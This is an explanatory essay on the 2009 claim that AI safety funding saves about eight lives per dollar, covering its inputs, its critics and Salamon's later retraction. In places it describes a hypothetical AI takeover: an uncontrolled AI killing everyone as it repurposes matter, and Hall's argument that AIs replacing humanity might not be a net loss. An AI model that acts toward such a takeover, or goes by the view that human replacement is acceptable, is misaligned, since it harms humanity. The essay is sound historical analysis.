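# Expected-value calculations for donating to AI safety, from the Singularity Institute to early effective altruism

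## What is an expected-value argument for giving to AI safety?

An expected-value argument for giving to AI safety is an argument that donating to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence saves more lives per dollar, averaged over everything that might happen, than donating to other charities. Supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that worked on making future AI safe, began to argue this way around 2009. They were concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. They estimated the chance that some effort would avert such a catastrophe, multiplied it by the number of lives at stake, and divided by the cost of the effort. The best-known estimate, about eight lives saved per dollar, came from a 2009 talk by Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute. GiveWell, a charity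 evaluator founded in 2007, estimated that its best health charities saved a life for several hundred dollars.

The calculation fits on one line. People have mostly argued about its inputs and how far to trust the result.

### The arithmetic

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can afford one of two programmes against a disease. One will save 400 people for certain. The other has a 90% chance of saving 500 people and a 10% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450 lives. Going by expected value, the charity should choose the second programme. The numbers come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the Institute's founders, who used them in a 2008 essay now online as *Feeling Moral* on the website Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky assumes that the 500th life saved counts for as much as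 the first.

The argument for AI safety has the same structure, with a much smaller probability and a much larger payoff:

lives saved per dollar = (chance that the effort averts catastrophe × lives at stake) ÷ cost of the effort

In an example with invented round numbers, a research programme costs $70 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all 7 billion people on Earth. Multiplying the chance by the lives gives 700,000 expected lives saved, and dividing by the cost gives 0.01 lives per dollar, or $100 per life. The programme saves nobody in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, but it still looks like a bargain because so many lives are at stake.

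This version counts only people alive now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2003 for also counting the people who could live in the future, which makes the result many orders of magnitude larger.

### Two easy mistakes

The chance in the formula is the chance that this particular effort averts the catastrophe, not the chance of the catastrophe itself, which is easy to enter by mistake. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if nobody funds the programme, and a 9.99% chance if somebody does. The difference is the 1 in 10,000 from the example. Entering 10% instead would give a result of ten lives saved per dollar, which is a thousand times too high.

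A person can think AI very dangerous and still think a given donation nearly worthless. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, held roughly this position in June 2010. He wrote in a GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later worked on the ethics of the far future, replied in the comments that cutting existential risk by 1% would save 70 million expected lives, counting only people who already exist. That correctly gives the top half of the formula, but it leaves open what a 1% cut would cost and whether any charity could deliver one. Another commenter, Ian Turner, pointed out that the effort might backfire and end life, in which case the chance of making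 the difference would be negative in the formula.

The other mistake, in the bottom half, is to divide a programme's whole benefit by its whole cost. This gives the average effect of a dollar, but a donor needs the marginal effect, which is what the next dollar would add. If the last $7 million of the invented programme adds only 1% of its benefit, those dollars save lives at $1,000 each, ten times the average cost. The average can also understate the marginal effect, because a small gift sometimes completes a project that would otherwise have failed. Karnofsky, introducing GiveWell to readers of the LessWrong forum, described its aim as finding charities with the best "actual impact per marginal dollar", so the people who would judge the AI figures were already familiar with the distinction.

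### The Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Singularity" was a popular word for the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and design still better machines. The Institute held a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It then sold the Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to avoid confusion between the two. In announcing the change, MIRI (2013) said the new name also suited its shift toward technical research.

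The figure of eight lives per dollar comes from Salamon's closing talk at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. The programme lists the talk as a "back of the envelope calculation". Salamon also spoke near the start of the Summit, and the other speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the investor Peter Thiel. More than 800 people came, according to an account reprinted with the programme in Andy Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009*.

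Salamon's opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, supported the calculation with four claims: that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an "intelligence explosion" may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save us. It may be sudden because software is easy to copy and edit. Once one digital mind exists, its makers can run many copies, test changes in minutes and set the improved versions to work on further improvements. Salamon argued that an uncontrolled explosion would be deadly even without malice, because for almost any goal a powerful system might have, there is some better use for the matter that people and their surroundings are made of. If that is right, everyone's life is at stake, which meant 6.7 billion lives at the time. The fourth claim bears on the other number in the top half of the formula, the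 chance of making the difference. Salamon held that nobody could steer the explosion once it had begun, but that researchers could make incremental progress beforehand, for instance in moral psychology and theoretical computer science. Without some such belief, the chance is zero, and so is the product, however many lives are at stake.

Much of the audience for these ideas gathered on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members used the slogan "shut up and multiply" to urge taking calculations like this seriously. The phrase comes from the same 2008 essay as the example of the 400 and the 500. Yudkowsky observed there that most people prefer to save the 400 for certain, but that most switch to the gamble when the same choice is described as 100 certain deaths against a 90% chance that no one dies. Because the wording alone reverses the preference,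 he concluded that how comfortable people feel with a plan is a poor guide when lives are at stake, and that one should do the multiplication and accept the result.

An early version of the LessWrong wiki entry *Shut up and multiply* describes trusting the math even when it feels wrong as "a key rationalist skill". A later version, by Yudkowsky, Nesov and colleagues, limits the slogan to cases where one can tell that the intuition went wrong and the calculation did not. It advises anyone who is unsure which case applies to do the math and then go with their gut. This is a large concession for calculations about AI catastrophe, where such uncertainty is normal.

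### Charities ranked by cost per life

GiveWell's founders wanted to know what donations to ordinary charities achieved, and they found the advertised figures far too optimistic. One campaign told donors that a $10 mosquito net saves a life, but most children who get a net would have survived without it. GiveWell quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's account of a correction by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who estimated that every hundred nets save one child a year and that a net lasts five years. A hundred nets would then save five children for $1,000, or $200 per life, which is twenty times the advertised price. Even that figure assumes that families use the nets they receive. GiveWell's own estimate for one charity that sold nets was about $820 per life.

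GiveWell made such estimates for several charities, and donors acted on them. Dario Amodei, then a physics graduate student at Princeton and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explained one such decision in *My donation for 2009*, a guest post on GiveWell's blog. Amodei had $10,000 to give. GiveWell's figures were about $545 per infant death averted for VillageReach, which got vaccines to clinics in Mozambique, and $150 to $750 per death averted for Stop TB, which supplied governments with tuberculosis treatment. Amodei chose VillageReach and hoped to save about 20 children. Amodei weighted an adult's death two or three times as heavily as an infant's, which made Stop TB the better choice on cost per life. But Amodei cared more that VillageReach had a short chain of steps between the money and the vaccinated child, and some way of checking each step. One of the checks was the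 marginal question of whether it had a clear plan for turning additional money into additional vaccines.

Estimates of this kind encouraged people to compare charities that did very different work. An early GiveWell post compared American job-placement charities, which spent $10,000 to $50,000 to make one person self-supporting, with a health charity in Africa that could save at least 50 lives for $50,000, and judged that the two were not close. In December 2010 Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, made a similar comparison for LessWrong readers in *Efficient Charity*. Sinick divided the Make-A-Wish Foundation's annual spending by the number of wishes it granted to seriously ill children and got $15,134 per wish, which would save 27 infants through VillageReach.

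GiveWell called anything under $5,000 per life saved excellent, but it gave its estimates only limited weight and put more trust in a charity's track record. Its confidence in such figures fell further in 2011, when it found that errors in a standard reference work on global health had made one published figure wrong by a factor of about 100. Its estimates still span wide ranges. In 2026, GiveWell's *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs* gave a range of $1,000 to $8,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements, depending on the place.

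The effective altruism (EA) movement, which uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, was forming around these estimates. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to the organisations that fight poverty most effectively, gained its first 30 members in November 2009. Jeff Kaufman's *When Did EA Start?* (2023) places the movement's beginnings between 2008, when it did not yet exist, and 2012, when it clearly did. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. Kaufman does not count the Singularity Institute's founding in 2000 as the start of EA because the Institute was not recognisably effective altruist at first and had no community around it, though both changed over time.

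People who already compared granting a wish with providing a vaccine, or a job in New York with a life in Africa, had no obvious reason to stop at poverty and health. They could compare any cause whose benefits could be expressed in lives per dollar. The Institute (now MIRI) appealed to donors in similar terms. In *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, from December 2010, it says that two donors have offered to match contributions, then asks whether the reader is interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defines as maximising the expected future benefit to humanity per charitable dollar. The Institute's audience also overlapped with GiveWell's. Karnofsky read LessWrong regularly, and by June 2010 GiveWell had received several requests for its view of the Institute.

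In the comments under Karnofsky's post that August, Paul Crowley asked how even the most efficient charity for people alive today could match one that achieves a relatively small reduction in existential risk, if the donor values total utility. When others objected that nobody could be confident such a charity worked, Crowley replied that a donor who follows the slogan "shut up and multiply" doesn't need confidence. The donor only needs to believe that the expected change in risk is downward and not negligible. Karnofsky agreed with Crowley's original statement, taken literally, but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that existential-risk charities were the best ones to support. He had not yet heard of a project that he was convinced would have a non-negligible effect on humanity's survival.

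The two kinds of figure also had very different sources, even when they shared a unit. VillageReach's $545 was based on a measured rise, from 68.9% to 95.4%, in the share of infants in one province of Mozambique who received the last dose of a standard vaccine. The corresponding number for AI safety had to come from somebody's judgement, because nobody could measure a catastrophe that had not happened.

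## How did a 2009 talk arrive at eight lives saved per dollar?

Salamon gave the talk in the last twenty minutes of the Summit. A schedule that the blogger andykittross (2009) posted a few days earlier lists it at 4:40 pm on the closing day, straight after a discussion between Yudkowsky, Thiel and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey. The talk was titled "How much it matters to know what matters", with "safety & ethics of AI" in brackets on the schedule. Much of it was about decision-making in general, with AI as the worked example. About twelve and a half minutes in, with the same claim on a slide, Salamon said that half a day of someone's time would save "something like 800 lives", and that $100 of funding would also save about 800. The funding figure works out to about eight lives per dollar.

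### Writing estimates down

Salamon complained that people act from roles rather than goals. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society, reports one of her examples in its live blog of the Summit, that people spend four years in medical school because the role of doctor matters to them, without first doing basic research on salaries. She proposed writing down rough estimates and planning from those. The blogger called this part of the talk a "strangely long wind-up" and suspected that filling a role can itself be a goal.

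The wind-up explains the title, though. Decision theorists call the gain from finding something out before acting the value of information. A hypothetical donor has $1,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will certainly save one life with the money. The second has a 10% chance of saving five lives and a 90% chance of saving none, so its expected value is half a life. If the donor can't learn any more, they give to the first charity and save one life. If they can first find out whether the second charity works, they save an average of 1.4 lives (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1). Finding out is therefore worth 0.4 lives, as much as giving another $400 to the first charity. With a million dollars and a thousand times as many lives at stake, it would be worth 400 lives, and the donor should be willing to spend weeks on it.

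J. Storrs Hall, who had worked on similar problems inside AI systems in the 1990s, liked this side of the talk. In the Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, Hall described its subject as how much time to spend thinking about what to think about.

Salamon offered two principles. One was to write estimates down explicitly, even when they are inaccurate. The other, which Yudkowsky later copied from a slide, was "Don't trust your estimates too much. Estimates in, estimates out." She repeated the warning about the AI figures, saying that they contained many simplifications and guesses and that anyone who concluded from them that the stakes might be high should recalculate more carefully. Taken that way, the calculation was a first pass to help people decide whether to do a second, and a very rough number is good enough for that.

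But Salamon then said that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that "the bargain seems robust". She said that even a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves gradually rather than suddenly, would lower the result by only about a factor of ten. This is much too strong a claim given the warning, and she later took it back.

### The four probabilities

Yudkowsky went through the video in 2013, during an argument on LessWrong about whether the talk was a version of Pascal's wager. In a comment under the heading *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he copied out the slide with the final calculation. A LessWrong post responding to the talk, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, gives the same four numbers.

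| What has to happen | Salamon's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually builds AI | 80% | 80% |
| That AI would kill us if it had no safeguards | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to create the safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work is the reason they manage it | 30% | 7.68% |

Each probability in the table is conditional on everything above it having come true. The 40%, for example, is the chance that safeguards succeed if AI arrives and would otherwise be deadly. Multiplying down the column gives 7.68%, which Salamon showed as 7%.

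Yudkowsky was suspicious of both 80% figures, which looked to him like the middling numbers people produce when they are unconsciously trying to sound reasonable. He thought the chance that anyone ever builds AI should be far higher than 80%, unless Salamon was allowing for something like a nanotechnological war wiping people out first. She may well have been, because the LessWrong post words this input as the chance of AI "before humanity dies otherwise". The other figure left a 20% chance of surviving AI built without safeguards, which he called an "amazing bonanza to get for free".

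He wrote only "No comment" on the 40%, although that figure looks generous given Salamon's opening talk the day before. She had called a safe intelligence explosion a tall order and said that people would have to get it right the first time.

Yudkowsky called the 30% "arguably too low" because even if MIRI failed and another group succeeded, that group would probably owe something to MIRI, since hardly anyone had seen AI safety as a problem to work on before. A critic in the same thread replied that owing something to MIRI isn't enough, because the 30% in the formula has to be the chance that everyone lives if the work is done but dies if it isn't.

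The critic is right about this. Suppose a future researcher gets a crucial idea from one of the Institute's papers, but would have found it elsewhere a year later, still in time to use it. The Institute would have influenced the work that saved humanity, but it would not have saved any lives. Yudkowsky's remark is a good reason to expect influence, but influence sets only an upper limit on the number Salamon needed. The critic was less careful in treating the 30% as a donor's confidence in the one organisation they chose. The slide refers to current work and doesn't specify how much of it was the Institute's.

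This last input also affects the estimate far more than the others do. If AI were certain to arrive and certain to kill everyone without safeguards, the product would rise only from 7.68% to 12%, which is less than double. The chance that current work is the reason for success can change the product much more, because it can be arbitrarily small. Lowering it from 30% to 3% reduces the product to 0.77%, and lowering it to 0.03% reduces the product to less than 1 in 10,000.

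### A 7% chance of what?

A blogger for The New Atlantis reported the 7% as the risk from AI, adding, "I guess she means a 7 percent chance of the world ending". The post, published while Salamon was still on stage, confused the chance of catastrophe with the chance of making the difference.

The four inputs imply a much larger risk from AI. They give a 64% chance that AI arrives and would be deadly without safeguards. People fail to create safeguards in 60% of those cases, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.64 × 0.6, or 38.4%. Without the current work, which accounts for 30% of the successes, the chance of getting the safeguards drops from 40% to 28%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.64 × 0.72, or about 46.1%. The difference is the 7.7% that the current work contributes. In Salamon's estimate, humanity was more likely than not to survive AI, but the risk was more than five times what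 readers of the live blog would have thought.

When a reader complained that they had no idea what the percentages meant, the LessWrong poster correctly explained that 7% was Salamon's estimate of the chance that the Institute's current work would save the world.

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* also puts the inputs to a use that fits the title of the talk rather well. The poster imagined two ways AI might turn out. In one, with a probability of 20%, intelligence is a clean, simple concept and progress is fast. Salamon's 7% applies there, and contributes 1.4%. In the other, with a probability of 60%, intelligence is messy, progress is slow, and developers have to rely on experiments as well as proofs. The poster used 70%, 80%, 30% and 20% for that case, rounded the product to 3%, and got a contribution of 1.8%. (The remaining 20% covered everything else.)

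The two contributions are about the same size, but they recommend different actions. The poster thought that the Institute was betting on clean AI and discouraging work on messy AI, which would do harm if AI turned out to be messy. In that case, a donation to the Institute might lose lives on average. It was therefore most valuable to find out which kind of AI to expect. One commenter didn't think the two kinds of work conflicted much, and said that extra work on clean AI probably did more good because most academic research was already on messy AI. The poster replied that very few people were trying to make messy AI safe.

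Other readers objected to the whole exercise. One wrote that statements like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" were "entirely devoid of content", and another pointed out that this number was Salamon's, not the poster's. The poster answered that the numbers could all be a lot smaller, and that the general shape of the problem was what mattered. This is a fair defence of the comparison between clean and messy AI, which stays the same if both contributions shrink equally. It doesn't work for the estimate of lives saved per dollar, which depends on how large the numbers are.

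### From 7% to 800 lives per $100

Seven percent of about 7 billion people is 490 million expected lives saved. To get from there to 800 lives per $100, Salamon must have divided by some total cost. The slide with the four probabilities doesn't include one, but 490 million lives at eight lives per dollar implies about $61 million. Salamon is not on record as giving this figure, which would be about $67 million if she used the unrounded 7.68%.

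Dividing 490 million lives by 800 lives per half-day likewise gives 612,500 half-days, or roughly 1,200 years of full-time work. This matches the total in dollars if a year of work costs about $50,000, which is $200 a day for 250 days. So Salamon seems to have had in mind an effort of about 1,200 working years, and to have spread the 7% evenly across it.

Spreading the benefit evenly across all dollars gives the average effect of a dollar, but the effect of one additional dollar is probably smaller. A commenter explained why in response to a similar, later calculation in the EA Forum post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*. The post divides an assumed 10% chance that safety researchers avert a disaster by the expected number of researchers. The commenter wrote that 500 researchers would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have.

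How much less the marginal dollar is worth than the average dollar depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the chance of success grows with the square root of spending, the marginal dollar is worth half the average, and eight lives become four. (If the chance is k√x after spending x dollars, the average dollar adds k/√x and the marginal dollar adds k/(2√x).) If returns diminish faster, the figure is lower still. On the other hand, hardly anyone had spent money on AI safety in 2009, and the early dollars on such a curve do more than the average. This raises the estimate only if the later money depends on the early money or would not otherwise come. If others were going to provide the $61 million regardless, a new donor was adding to the end of the curve.

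In 2011 a LessWrong commenter who had not watched the talk converted eight lives saved per dollar into a chance of averting extinction. Eight lives is about a billionth of 7 billion, so each dollar would have to lower the chance of extinction by about one in a billion. The commenter calculated that doubling the Institute's budget for a year would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of averting extinction. The commenter left out donation matching and diminishing returns.

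This implies a yearly budget of around $500,000, so $61 million would have funded the Institute at its size then for more than 120 years. The 7% therefore makes more sense as the effect of a much bigger effort, whether by a larger Institute or by anyone doing early work on AI safety. A donation to the Institute saves eight lives per dollar only if the Institute does as much good per dollar as that effort does on average. Salamon's listeners could easily miss this assumption, because according to The New Atlantis she ended by saying that people should think "damn hard" about the Singularity and should fund AI research and the Institute.

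Eight lives per dollar sounds far more impressive than a one-in-a-billion chance per dollar of preventing extinction, but they are the same estimate. It is useful to restate it as a small research group having a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction, because people may have some feeling for whether that is plausible. The 2011 commenter thought this chance was not obviously crazy, but too high to assign to an organisation merely because it claimed to work on the problem. Another reader doubted that any credible method could give an answer ten times lower. A third thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like eight lives per dollar was probably wrong.

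In the 2013 argument, Yudkowsky's critic at first attributed the 1 in 2,000 figure to the talk. Yudkowsky, who had promised to disown any argument that rested on such a small chance, looked for it on the slides and found only the 7%. Both numbers were correct, but the 7% applies to the whole effort and the 1 in 2,000 to one extra year's budget.

Comparing costs also shows what Salamon could have meant by "robust". Eight lives per dollar is 12.5 cents per life, and GiveWell's figure of $545 for VillageReach is 4,360 times as much. Allowing for a soft takeoff raises the cost to $1.25 per life, which still leaves AI safety ahead by a factor of more than 400. If the other original inputs stayed the same, the 30% would have to fall to about 1 in 14,500 for the two costs to be equal.

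So the estimate could be wrong by an enormous factor and still come out ahead in the comparison. But nobody knew whether the actual error was smaller than that. There was no track record, or any other way to tell a 30% chance that current work would make the difference from a 1 in 1,000 chance, and talking to many people who share one's assumptions is weak evidence. A large margin is reassuring when the inputs are measured, but here it mainly shows how much the 7 billion figure contributes to the result.

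### Whose lives?

Those 7 billion are a single generation. The opening talk had counted the people then alive "plus all potential progeny", and the closing talk kept the addition: the slide gives the value at stake as 7 billion lives plus all future generations. But Salamon did not put a number on the future generations, and the 800 lives per $100 leave them out. (Strictly speaking, the 80% chance of AI covers its arrival at any date, so the 7 billion stand for whoever is alive when it comes. Many people in the audience might not be.)

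Leaving the future out makes the calculation look much less strange and the figure easier to compare with GiveWell's, since both then concern people living now or in the near future. Before watching the video, Yudkowsky called 7 billion a "stupidly low number" because he thought the distant future matters more than everyone now alive. He suspected that the speaker had unconsciously used low numbers to make the lives saved per dollar seem reasonable in human terms. He softened once he saw that the slide mentioned future generations, since that made 7 billion a lower bound on the value at stake. The LessWrong poster took the same approach and wrote the stakes as 7 billion lives "times n".

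Although the number is a lower bound for the lives at stake, the result of the calculation is not, because the probabilities could easily be too high.

Hall thought that the AIs had also been left out. People value humans above animals and animals above plants, Hall argued, because of qualities that go along with intelligence, such as sentience, complexity and understanding. Future AIs would have these qualities at least as much as humans do, and superintelligent ones might have more of them. On this view, it would be selfish to count the good or harm that AIs do to us and ignore how their own lives go. Hall proposed extending Kant's rule that people must be treated as ends and never merely as means to cover any sentient intelligence.

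Hall called this a quibble and agreed with Salamon's conclusion, which he took to be that people should put a lot more effort into AI and nanotechnology. He also suggested that she and Yudkowsky had unintentionally made one of the best cases for developing AI as fast as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what the Institute wanted people to conclude. Both had described how badly humans make decisions, and a machine wouldn't need to be very good to do better.

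The quibble is also bigger than Hall made it sound. Salamon's calculation uses H, the value of the human lives at stake. If we also count the AIs' own lives, which have value G if the safeguards work and B if AI kills everyone, the gain from averting the catastrophe is H + G − B. This is more than she estimated if AIs flourish alongside people in the good outcome. It is less if the AIs that replaced humanity would have lives so numerous or so rich that B is greater than G, and if B is large enough, the gain is negative.

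Salamon's opening talk contains part of an answer. She said that people care about things like curiosity, play and love because of how human minds are built, and that an AI with other goals is no more likely to share those values than aliens are to share our language. If so, the AIs that killed everyone might have little in their lives that humans would recognise as good. Hall could reply that they might still be conscious, and that a mind needn't enjoy what we enjoy to matter.

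The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*. One reader asked why everyone was so worried about humanity when the continuation of intelligent life in any form was surely more important. Another replied that the kinds of life worth caring about form a category broader than humanity but "far narrower than 'all intelligent minds'". On that view, an AI that killed everyone would probably fall outside it, so B would be close to zero and Hall's correction could only raise Salamon's estimate.

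## Did the Singularity Institute use the figure to raise money?

The Institute's official appeals of December 2009, December 2010 and July 2011 did not include the figure of eight lives per dollar. In each appeal, the Institute claimed that a donation would do an unusual amount of good, without saying how much. Supporters quoted the figure to possible donors in the discussions around the appeals, and the Institute's president endorsed it there.

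### The official appeals

The first of the three, MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), went out eleven weeks after Salamon's talk. (The Institute's website now shows the new name even on pages from before 2013.) It offers donors "unusually good philanthropic returns", meaning better odds of a good Singularity and lower odds of human extinction. Five sponsors had promised to match donations up to $100,000.

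Donors could also choose which of the Institute's grant proposals to support. One supporter's blog post, *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), reproduces the budget for a conference paper on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. The paper would cost $5,960, with $1,400 for conference fees, flights and a motel, and $4,560 for 1.9 months of a researcher's time. Anyone giving at least $1,000 could contact Salamon to discuss a new topic.

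So donors knew the price of a paper to the nearest ten dollars, but the budget had no estimate of what the paper would achieve. At eight lives per dollar, it would have saved 47,680 people. That estimate would have looked ridiculous beside the budget's motel costs, partly because of its size. Salamon's figure was also an average over an effort that would have cost around $61 million, so it is a very poor guide to the value of any single paper.

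The December 2010 appeal, which introduced "optimal philanthropy" to the Institute's donors, is no more specific. It calls work on the intelligence explosion "an extraordinary chance to make a difference" and quotes Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and one of the two sponsors. Tallinn thought that humanity had only one chance to hand over to machines safely and that the importance of the Institute's work "cannot be overestimated".

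By 2011, the Institute had more work to report. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) lists what the Institute had done since the start of 2010, including seven research papers, a Singularity Summit in San Francisco, smaller ones in Australia and Salt Lake City, a "Rationality Minicamp", and help for Chalmers with a paper on the Singularity. The list is evidence that the Institute was busy and that some respected academics took it seriously, but it doesn't show how much any of the work lowered the risk from AI.

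The 2011 text comes closest to a claim about effect per dollar when it quotes Thiel, a donor and Summit speaker. Thiel says that the key question for an investor is always how much leverage the money gets, and calls the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". Lives per dollar measures leverage, so Thiel was making the same kind of claim as Salamon, but he gave no number to check. The appeal also says that matching lets donors double their impact, which is true only if the sponsors would otherwise have kept their $125,000 or spent it on something less useful.

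### The missing paper

MIRI also promised "well-researched documents making the case for existential risk reduction as optimal philanthropy" for the coming year. These would have been the natural place for a careful version of Salamon's calculation, with stated assumptions and a named author.

The Institute had already been trying to get something like this written. One of the projects in the 2010 challenge was a paper on AI risk and philanthropy. When a LessWrong reader asked what had happened to the challenge papers, one of the Institute's researchers replied that an outside author had taken on the philanthropy paper and never delivered it, and that the person who took over had not finished. The researcher blamed the delays to the challenge papers largely on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Several of the other papers reached conferences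 or edited volumes.

The Institute apparently never published its promised case for optimal philanthropy, at least not as the kind of document it had described. The nearest substitute was a forum post, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), written three years after the talk by Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director in 2011. He was answering objections from Karnofsky, the Institute's main critic, and argued that the Institute was an important target for optimal philanthropy. Karnofsky was not convinced, and replied that Muehlhauser's argument for putting AI first covered only how beneficial it would be to address the problem well, and not how likely a donor was to be able to help. That likelihood is the input that matters most to the eight-lives figure.

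### In the comments

Supporters were less restrained than the appeals. In the comments on *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, the LessWrong copy of the 2010 appeal, readers argued about whether it was rational to give away all of one's savings. One commenter argued that anybody who judges actions by their consequences and gives the Institute $10,000 must believe that this does much more good than saving a child's life in the developing world, and asked whether such a person would let even a handful of children die to protect their credit rating. The commenter was not convinced that the Institute would do that much good, but donors who read the thread still saw it compared with GiveWell's kind of charity, even without a number.

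In the thread under the 2011 appeal, a donor called Rain, who had given the entire balance of a bank account the winter before, cited Salamon's talk as showing that the Institute saved eight lives for every dollar it received. Michael Vassar, whom Timelines Wiki lists as the Institute's president from 2009 to 2012, wrote that the figure matched his own estimates. He also doubted that any credible procedure could give an answer ten times lower.

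Vassar's claim went further than Salamon's. He ruled out the tenfold drop that she had allowed for in case of a soft takeoff, and he omitted her warning against trusting the numbers too much.

It seems fair to say that the Institute did not advertise the figure, but that its president, Vassar, vouched for it to people who were deciding whether to give. He was writing unofficially in a forum thread, where people say things they would never put in a brochure. But the thread was attached to an appeal with a deadline of 31 August, and possible donors were reading it. One of them, Peter Wildeford, replied that eight lives per dollar was "an awful, awful lot", and that the Institute would get his money if the claim was true. The president's endorsement mattered there, probably more than anything in the official text.

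The thread also influenced how critics saw the Institute. Dmytry Lavrov's *All heil the Robot Jesus* (2012) treats eight lives per dollar as the Institute's estimate of its own performance. Lavrov describes Rain as someone the Institute had talked into giving, and says that Vassar and another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, explained why it was irrational to react with disbelief.

Lavrov's main complaint was that the number wasn't an expected value, because it added up only the good outcomes. Lavrov imagined a butterfly whose every wingbeat has a 1% chance of causing hurricanes that kill 800 people. Stopping one wingbeat could cause a hurricane just as easily as prevent one, but a calculation that counts only the prevented hurricanes credits it with saving eight lives. The Institute could also do harm, for example if its staff annoyed the editors of important journals and so made serious safety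 research harder to publish.

The objection does apply to Salamon's slide, which includes a probability that current work is the reason people succeed in making AI safe, but none that it is the reason they fail. Lavrov goes too far in concluding that such estimates should be ignored, since no estimate, even for vaccines, covers every consequence. But without measured results like VillageReach's, it is much harder to know that the omitted harms are small.

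### Was it a claim about the Institute?

By then, even people who remembered the talk were unsure what the figure referred to. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant recalled that Salamon had arrived at eight lives per dollar, "no doubt impressively caveated". Another couldn't say without rewatching the video whether she had meant donations to the Institute or to existential risk reduction in general. Somebody helping to run the Institute wrote in the same discussion that they were less certain than Yudkowsky how much a donation there reduced risk compared with one to other groups, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. They had become more optimistic over the previous six months because the organisation was improving. If the value of a donation depended on how well the Institute was run, an average for the whole field couldn't show what a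 dollar given to the Institute would achieve.

People began to quarrel over the question after Alexander Kruel, a blogger who often criticised the Institute, published a list of numbers about it on 22 September 2013. One entry read "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", followed by Salamon's name. Somebody then cited the line on LessWrong in a discussion of overconfident claims in effective altruism, alongside GiveWell's expectation in 2009 that VillageReach would save lives for under $1,000 each.

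Kruel's line can't be a quotation, because the Institute was not yet called MIRI in 2009 and Salamon's slide referred to "funding" without specifying whose. One of Salamon's defenders called the line a serious misrepresentation. According to this defender, the talk had estimated the value of a good outcome from AI, and MIRI worked on only one way to reach it, so a dollar given to MIRI could not be treated as equivalent to a dollar spent on the whole problem.

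That is right about the arithmetic, but Salamon's closing appeal for funding, as The New Atlantis reported it, included the Institute. The report is a bored blogger's one-line paraphrase, and it lists AI research first, so it doesn't prove that she meant the figure to describe gifts to the Institute. But it does make Kruel's reading a natural one, since the audience heard the figure and the recommendation within eight minutes of each other, from the same Institute researcher. Rain, a supporter, had read the figure the same way two years before Kruel, and the Institute's president had responded by endorsing the number. Kruel was repeating a version of the claim that the Institute's own side had circulated.

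The defender also complained that Kruel had left out the caveats. Others answered that the number was hardly a casual aside, since it was on the slide as Salamon said it, and that she had called the bargain robust. Both sides could quote the talk accurately. Kruel's one-line entry does omit the warning, but a defence that mentions only the warning doesn't explain why people took the number seriously.

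Some of the argument was about Kruel's character. A few weeks before publishing the list, Kruel had admitted to often mocking MIRI when more serious criticism would have been better. This has little bearing on whether the line was accurate, which anyone could check against the video.

Another critic thought the attribution hardly mattered. They called the calculation a "travesty of a Fermi estimate" (a Fermi estimate is a rough answer built from several guessed factors) and said that Salamon had made up numbers to get a self-serving result. Her working for the Institute doesn't make her inputs wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat Vassar's matching estimates as an independent check.

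### Muehlhauser and Salamon revise the claim

Muehlhauser first defended the talk in the same discussion, objecting that Kruel had presented the number without its context and quoting Salamon's warning about simplifications and guesses. But he also quoted her remark that the bargain seemed robust, and wrote that he "definitely" disagreed with it.

Salamon agreed with him. She wrote that the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. Her estimate of what a donation toward reducing AI risk achieves was now "lower (though still high)".

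Her defender counted this retraction as another point against Kruel, which is unfair because she made it only after Kruel's list came out. When somebody asked whether the estimate was MIRI's official position, since nobody had ever withdrawn it, someone on MIRI's side replied that the organisation had no official positions on research questions, only the opinions of individuals at a given time. This is normal for a research group, but for donors it meant that the president could endorse a number in public without the Institute ever having to defend or correct it.

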